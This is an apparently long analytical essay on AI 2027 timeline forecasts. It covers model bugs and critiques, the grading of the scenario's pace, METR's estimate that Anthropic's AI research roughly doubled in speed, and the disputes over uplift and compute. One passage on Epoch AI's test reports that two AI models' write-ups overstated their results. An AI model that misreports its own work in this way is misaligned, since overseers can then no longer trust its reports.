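The supplement shows that the reasons behind some of these numbers were weak. To estimate the delay for work without tests or clear instructions, Lifland first guessed that not letting an AI make several attempts and keep the best would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because such work is much harder still, then by 10% to 50% because earlier progress would already have closed part of the gap. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed about right.

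The results for the superhuman coder were:

| Median year | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch used the same framework as its co-authors and got a date four to five years later than theirs. The AI 2027 scenario followed the early end of this range. The uncertainty within each forecast was larger than the gap between them. Lifland's 80% interval, for example, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

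### The most likely year and the median

None of these overall medians is 2027. The scenario's authors chose that year because they thought it the most likely single year (the mode). At publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 8% to 2029 and 45% to all later years. Her mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but she gives a 65% chance that the event will come later, and her median falls in 2029.

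Few readers noticed the difference between the mode and the median. When the authors published new medians around the end of 2025, several newspapers compared them with the old mode and so overstated the delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists such errors in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere. It also concedes that the group had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Readers were always likely to take a scenario with a year in its title as a prediction for that year, and the authors did not add a note about the mode to its front page until November 2025.

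### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes online as titotal. It focuses on the superexponential curve. As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches T/a, which is 45 months here. The time horizon becomes infinite at that point, so the curve reaches any target within 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon.

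A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve, they delay Lifland's target by only about eight months. In the user's simulation, the most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues that the test changes one input when it should change two. If doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it leaves the forecast heavily dependent on the rate at which doublings get shorter. Lifland's target is 51 months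 away if that rate is 5% and 28 months away if it is 15%. The original model fixed the rate at 10% with no uncertainty.

METR's data could not determine the value of *a*, or even the kind of curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 available data points, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With four more curves, each with a plausible story behind it, the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

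The AI Futures Project relies more on theory. An AI that can do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computation, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument when they introduced the time horizon. The group also thinks that very long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks.

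The argument from infinite horizons is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate its strength by intuition, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. The next version of the model uses a single rate with a median of 8%, much closer to his estimate for the shorter tasks than for the longer ones.

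### What the authors corrected

titotal's most costly discovery was about the speed-up from AI research assistance. They ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow exponentially. If it started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5, the halfway value should have been

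1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Correcting this delayed the median by about nine months.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change took better account of diminishing returns to research and added 13 months to the time-horizon model's forecast. All the corrections together moved that model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

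Most of this delay came from how the model treated AI's contribution to research, for which there was very little data. The METR figures that people argued about most did not change. Readers could have seen that the research speed-up mattered, because titotal had found that removing it from the original benchmark-and-gaps model delayed Lifland's median by four years.

titotal also found that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, because the forecasters had set the date for a score of 1.5 by hand. The supplement did list those dates, but the authors agreed that it should have been clearer. On a related point, judgment did better than curve-fitting. titotal noted that a curve fitted to the scores alone would have put the maximum close to the existing record of about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed a ceiling of 2.0, and by the end of 2025 the best score was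 1.13.

A graph that the authors had shared widely turned out to be a simplified illustration rather than the output of either model. They later found that a coding error had made its curve rise too fast in 2025. Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI results as landing on this curve. The AI Futures Project replies that the real model predicted slower growth that year, so the same results would have supported it even more strongly. That may be right, but readers had no way to know that the curve did not come from the model.

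titotal and the AI Futures Project also disagree about whether to publish such models at all. titotal wants strong theory or a good fit to past data before anyone bases life decisions on a forecast, and knew of people who had based such decisions on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid assumptions about AI when they choose, for example, whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. The criticism supports part of that defence, since nobody could have checked an unpublished intuition for errors like the nine-month bug. But the elaborate graphs probably made the forecast look better supported than it was. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

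### Grading the scenario's pace

*AI 2027* contains many predictions for 2025 and 2026, so its authors could check those long before anyone knows when a superhuman coder will arrive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a "pace of progress" for each quantity. A pace of 1 means that progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65.

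OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion about two months later, in June, but OpenAI took about six months, reaching it in October. By this rough measure, its valuation grew about a third as fast as in the scenario.

If progress runs at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, an event m months into the scenario should take m/p months. The scenario has AI take over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

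The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. They first grouped predictions into categories and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if four benchmark predictions have a pace of 0.9 and one valuation prediction has a pace of 0.3, the five predictions average 0.78, but the two categories average 0.6. Grouping stops several measures of nearly the same thing from dominating the result, though deciding which predictions belong together takes judgment. The date for automated coding differs by about 11 months between a pace of 58% and a pace of 84%.

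Most of the misses in 2025 were predictions of faster progress than occurred:

| Quantity | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | the model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
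| 80% time horizon | the published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

Revenue was the clearest miss in the other direction. The two rows for the time horizon differ because Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the same AI progress with two standards. Progress was slightly ahead of their model but a third behind the faulty graph that most readers had seen.

By July more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging. But they had also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing old predictions is sensible for measuring the current pace, but it may account for some of the rise since February.

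The largest numerical miss in August was public interest in AI, which had not increased according to the survey used to measure it. The authors suspected that they had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more than the authors' impression, since people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One author agreed that outsiders with no other information should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

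Several of the scenario's descriptions of mid-2026 also did not come true. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security described for OpenBrain. The authors judged the scenario about right on how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones.

Grading one's own forecasts is especially difficult when the outcome is also an estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo supplied the prediction, the starting point and the result for uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Uplift came out well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. That revision counted against them, and they published their predictions and gradings in a spreadsheet, so there is little sign that they graded themselves generously. Still, no outsider chose the metrics. The pace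 so far also provides little evidence about the later part of the scenario, in which AI itself drives the research.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the team replaced both of its old models with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers if it had to choose. This is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The authors' medians have since moved in both directions:

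| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | New data, new METR tasks and changed judgments |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |

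The December delay came mostly from changes to the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Their personal medians moved by only about two years because they were already later than the old model's forecast. Events also contributed to the delay, and in November Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

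In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR's new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend since 2024. METR had also changed its tasks, which made the trend look steeper even for older AI systems. Partly for these two reasons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

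Assuming a steady trend shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to one of three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at his old rate. The faster rate alone shortens this to 50 months, and the lower target alone to 60, so the change in doubling time mattered about twice as much as the change in target. The lower target was purely a judgment. METR's data informed the doubling time, but choosing which part of the trend to extend still took judgment.

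The August update moved Kokotajlo's median about half a year earlier and Lifland's slightly less. This time the main cause was the model, which now drew on evidence besides the time horizon. The authors also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, although some did not. The August dates are therefore not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

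### Uplift and revenue

The authors wanted alternatives to the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A METR researcher had reached a similar view in February in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which calls the time horizon too poorly defined for this purpose and suggests that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges.

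An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the August method extends the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift at AI companies was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that it would take an uplift of 20 to match an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

until May 2028.

The target is easier to define than a time horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff gave an average estimate of 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder to May 2029, while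 an uplift of 4 brings it forward to autumn 2027.

The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's staff. Their estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model had been unusually good for its date. They argue correctly that staff who exaggerate by a constant factor would not distort the growth rate. However, the rate would be distorted if staff became more enthusiastic over those months. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt felt growth was slower.

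The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The authors then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Company accounts are more objective than staff surveys, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and the authors assumed growth would slow to five- to sevenfold.

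All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he writes that they did so "independently", which makes him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without first calculating what they implied. The authors acknowledge that they may still have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs.

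The measurements are largely separate. A mistake in METR's task lengths would not change Anthropic's revenue, and a biased staff survey would not change METR's results, so the new methods protect the forecast against some errors. But the same people judged the target for every method, and all three methods feed into the same model of how computing power, algorithms and AI assistance will grow. If that model overestimates future growth, all three dates will be too early. By the formula for correlated errors, three estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Nobody knows the actual correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

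Kokotajlo found further support in the grading of *AI 2027*, because progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. That check is even less independent, since the graded quantities include the time horizon, uplift and revenue, and so it reuses much of the same evidence.

The forecasters have also influenced one another. In 2021, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060, roughly the same as Karnofsky's, which drew on Cotra's model. Lifland later moved his to 2035, partly, he says, because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. In early 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmark-and-gaps argument convinced him.

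Even so, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart in August 2026, with Halstead's, January 2029, between them. They differed far more on how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland sets his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in April 2025, choosing 2030 when the benchmark-and-gaps model gave December 2028, and he thinks the later date now looks closer to the truth.

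## METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic and the forecasts that rest on it

The AI Futures Project revised its August forecasts within three months. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

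The biggest reason for the change was a report METR had published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received hands-on access to Anthropic's unreleased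 models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released by dating them from the day most employees could use them.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
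|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of scale. The scale matters because an index of this kind has no natural unit. For example, how much a model improves by solving the last tenth of a benchmark depends on how much harder those problems are than the rest. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

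The ratio also depends on the earlier pace. Anthropic may have gone through an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If its typical earlier pace were 20% higher than the one measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower result of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

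A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, because one exceptional model added nine. Someone who takes 19 as the new yearly rate will expect a rise of 38 points over the next two years, but the index will rise by only 20 if growth returns to 10 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, but that the newer internal models don't. METR concluded only that the internal models made a lasting change more plausible.

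METR's overall figure of 2 is a judgment that also takes the redacted evidence into account. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. It applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks progress on other work. But the summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a Scripps News report on METR's findings, states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without giving a range or mentioning the kind of task.

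### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic did so and whether any findings depended on what was missing. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made them to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

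The redactions limit what readers know, but METR saw the evidence behind them and kept control of its methods and conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

A more serious concern is that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for evidence. Partway through the process, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also relies on companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce its access in future.

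However, METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project had relied on in August, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because the result went against the team's expectations, it is less likely to be wishful thinking.

Anthropic's figures were also close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated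 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This agreement supports METR's arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about the speed-up itself because METR and Anthropic worked from the same internal data.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. But publication would at least let outsiders debate those interpretations, whereas now they must decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

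### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the speed-up that AI had caused, since its model simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If several causes each multiply the pace, their shares should be measured on a logarithmic scale, so AI's factor is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

The remaining causes contribute 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. Splitting the increase by ordinary addition would give AI 1.8, so the method of splitting hardly matters. The two inputs matter much more:

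| Total pace | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.55 |

According to Lifland and colleagues, a factor of 1.7 puts the world about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI does not speed up research that much until about spring 2027. In August the same group had judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The two findings are compatible because the August figure averaged many quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, while the November one concerns only AI's effect on research. But the five-month lead depends on both of METR's central estimates. If the total pace were 1.3, or AI's share were 40%, AI's factor would be about 1.2 or 1.3. The scenario reached those levels earlier, so the lead would be smaller and might disappear.

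### How far the dates move

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this evidence into dates:

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
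| Extending the gain in uplift per point of the capabilities index | Staff reports, or an assumption that automation began within the past year | December or July 2027 |
| Extending the share of research that AI automates | Anthropic's ratings of its own work | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Staff reports | mid-2028 |

They also cite a simple model by Davidson, which implies a date in 2027 if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

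The first method gives the earliest date and depends most on METR. The AI Futures Model runs many simulated futures, each with different values for its uncertain inputs. The method keeps only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Very few qualify, since even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by then at less than 4%.

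If the factor were 1.2 or 1.3 instead, the filter would select futures close to what Greenblatt had expected before the report, and there would be little reason to abandon the August forecasts, in which Kokotajlo's median was around the end of 2028. The choice of input could therefore move this method's date by almost two years. The forecasters also tried a second condition, that AI's factor had been 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later because it implied slower growth than in most of the futures that had passed the first test.

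Filtering also treats the 1.7 as known, when it is an uncertain estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 and 96% to a smaller one. For the larger speed-up to become more likely than not, METR's findings would have to be more than

0.96 / 0.04 = 24

times as likely if the larger speed-up were real than if it were not. METR would not have been surprised by a total pace of 1.3, so its findings can hardly be that decisive.

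The forecaster could also decide that the 4% was wrong. Lifland and colleagues seem to lean toward this view, since they looked for mistakes in their model that would explain the surprise. They call that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. But if the model was wrong about 2026, it is doubtful that the few runs that happen to match November predict 2027 well.

The straight-line method is less sensitive to METR's figure. It tracks "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing, and assumes that research taste keeps improving at the recent pace. Suppose that pace is twice the earlier one, and AI reaches the target in September 2027, 12 months after September 2026. With no acceleration, it would take 24 months, until September 2028. At 1.3 times the earlier pace it would take about 18 months, until March 2028, and at three times the earlier pace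 it would take eight months, until May 2027.

This calculation is rough because it leaves the starting point unchanged, but the date varies by only ten months across METR's whole range. AI's share of the acceleration doesn't affect the date, because the method projects the total pace forward whatever its cause. The date depends more on the authors' judgments of how good AI's research taste already is and how good it has to become, neither of which any benchmark measures directly.

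The two methods that extend the automation share and reported uplift don't use METR's estimate, and they give late 2027 and mid-2028. In November, someone who ignored METR's report could still have moved their forecast to an earlier date. However, both methods rely on numbers from Anthropic's staff and models, so almost all the evidence for the new dates comes from one company. Slower progress at other companies wouldn't make the dates wrong, because the forecast is about the first company to reach the milestone. But something peculiar to Anthropic could have distorted the results of every method.

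### AI or more computing power

METR's figure of 80% is the input with the least public support. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably had a large effect in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

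The most detailed objection comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Companies use computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and METR's statement about training does not cover those experiments. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to give them K times as much computing power. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that comes from AI and 45% from the extra computing power. Applying this split to METR's 80% leaves AI with 44% and the experiments with 36%. AI's factor falls from 1.74 to 2^0.44 ≈ 1.36.

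Some of the interviews support him. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. More experiments need more computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and steady growth of four times a year would not by itself make progress speed up. Spending would have to grow faster than before, or a larger share of it would have to go to research.

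Tadepalli's split also assumes that the company can buy more computing power without paying more for each unit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's article, reports that he thinks this assumption is probably false. If the cost of each extra unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, AI's share would return to 80%.

The dispute is partly about what to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then neither the speed-up from AI nor the one from extra computing power would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli asks what AI would have achieved with the old amount of computing power. His approach is more useful for predicting the effects of a chip shortage or government restrictions on chips, while METR's may be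 better for a forecast in which companies can keep buying them. The AI Futures Project's model treats computing power as a separate input, so the project needs to know whether the share of the speed-up credited to AI already includes the effect of extra computing power. Otherwise, the model may count that computing power twice.

### How much faster the researchers are

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the work of researchers. Cotra explains why. Effective compute grows through both training computation and better software, and on a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add up. Say that software supplied a share s of earlier growth and training computation keeps growing at its old rate. To make total progress T times as fast, software progress must then become

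1 + (T − 1) / s

times as fast. Doubling the total requires 2.5 times faster software progress if s is two thirds, and three times if s is one half. Labour is only one of the two things that software progress needs, along with experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, which is about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for a somewhat lower figure, and her range is 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

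She points out that this agrees surprisingly well with informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which Anthropic's employees said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is also weak confirmation, because the calculation could have matched almost any answer. If AI caused the whole acceleration and s is one half, a total pace of 1.3 requires labour to be 2.6 times as productive, and a pace of 3 requires it to be 25 times as productive, before allowing for ideas running out.

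METR has good reason to distrust such polls. In 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers in the trial overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's employees overestimated it to the same degree, their twelvefold gain would be about eightfold, which is still a large gain. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies, because the people, tools and work were different. The trial shows that people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, but an error of that size could not turn a twelvefold gain into a loss.

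The trial is also out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. As AI improves, it is also harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes it harder to run the kind of trial that showed developers' self-reports were mistaken.

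Even an accurate report of how much faster people work with AI may not show how much more value they produce. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. A researcher who uses AI to produce ten unnecessary charts has worked much faster without achieving more. AI can also let someone achieve more without working faster, by taking on more valuable work. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in its February risk report. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

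Records of output don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate how much this implies coding agents alone help researchers, and every model gave an uplift of more than 2. He assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025, which may not hold for code that AI writes. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

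A change in this number can move a forecast by years. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making research labour about 1.55 times as fast. He wrote that if he came to believe it was 4 times, he would expect overall progress to be about 1.75 times as fast, and his median for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to perhaps 1.3. By November, METR's estimate implied an overall speed-up of almost exactly 1.75 times.

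### Helping with research and doing it alone

A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do more than help people. METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training models without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is among the redacted material.

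Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The share would pass 90% in December 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, or around February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped logistic curve. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

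The ratings behind the 26% came from Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gives some reason to doubt how well AI judges AI's work. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

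This result doesn't contradict METR's estimate, since an AI that can't invent a good method may still save people days of work in testing their own ideas. It is stronger evidence against the step from a 1.7-fold speed-up to a Superhuman AI Researcher within about a year. But Epoch AI used only one task, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than the ones it tested. The AI Futures Project's straight-line method assumes that research taste will keep improving steadily until it reaches the necessary level. Researchers could check this assumption with a series of tests like Epoch AI's, on methods the models can't have read about.

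### One report, many revisions

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several other forecasters, including Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, changed their views in response to METR's report. The same estimate prompted these updates, so they are not independent confirmations that AI is close to automating research. The people involved also consult one another. For example, Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for helping with her article interpreting the report.

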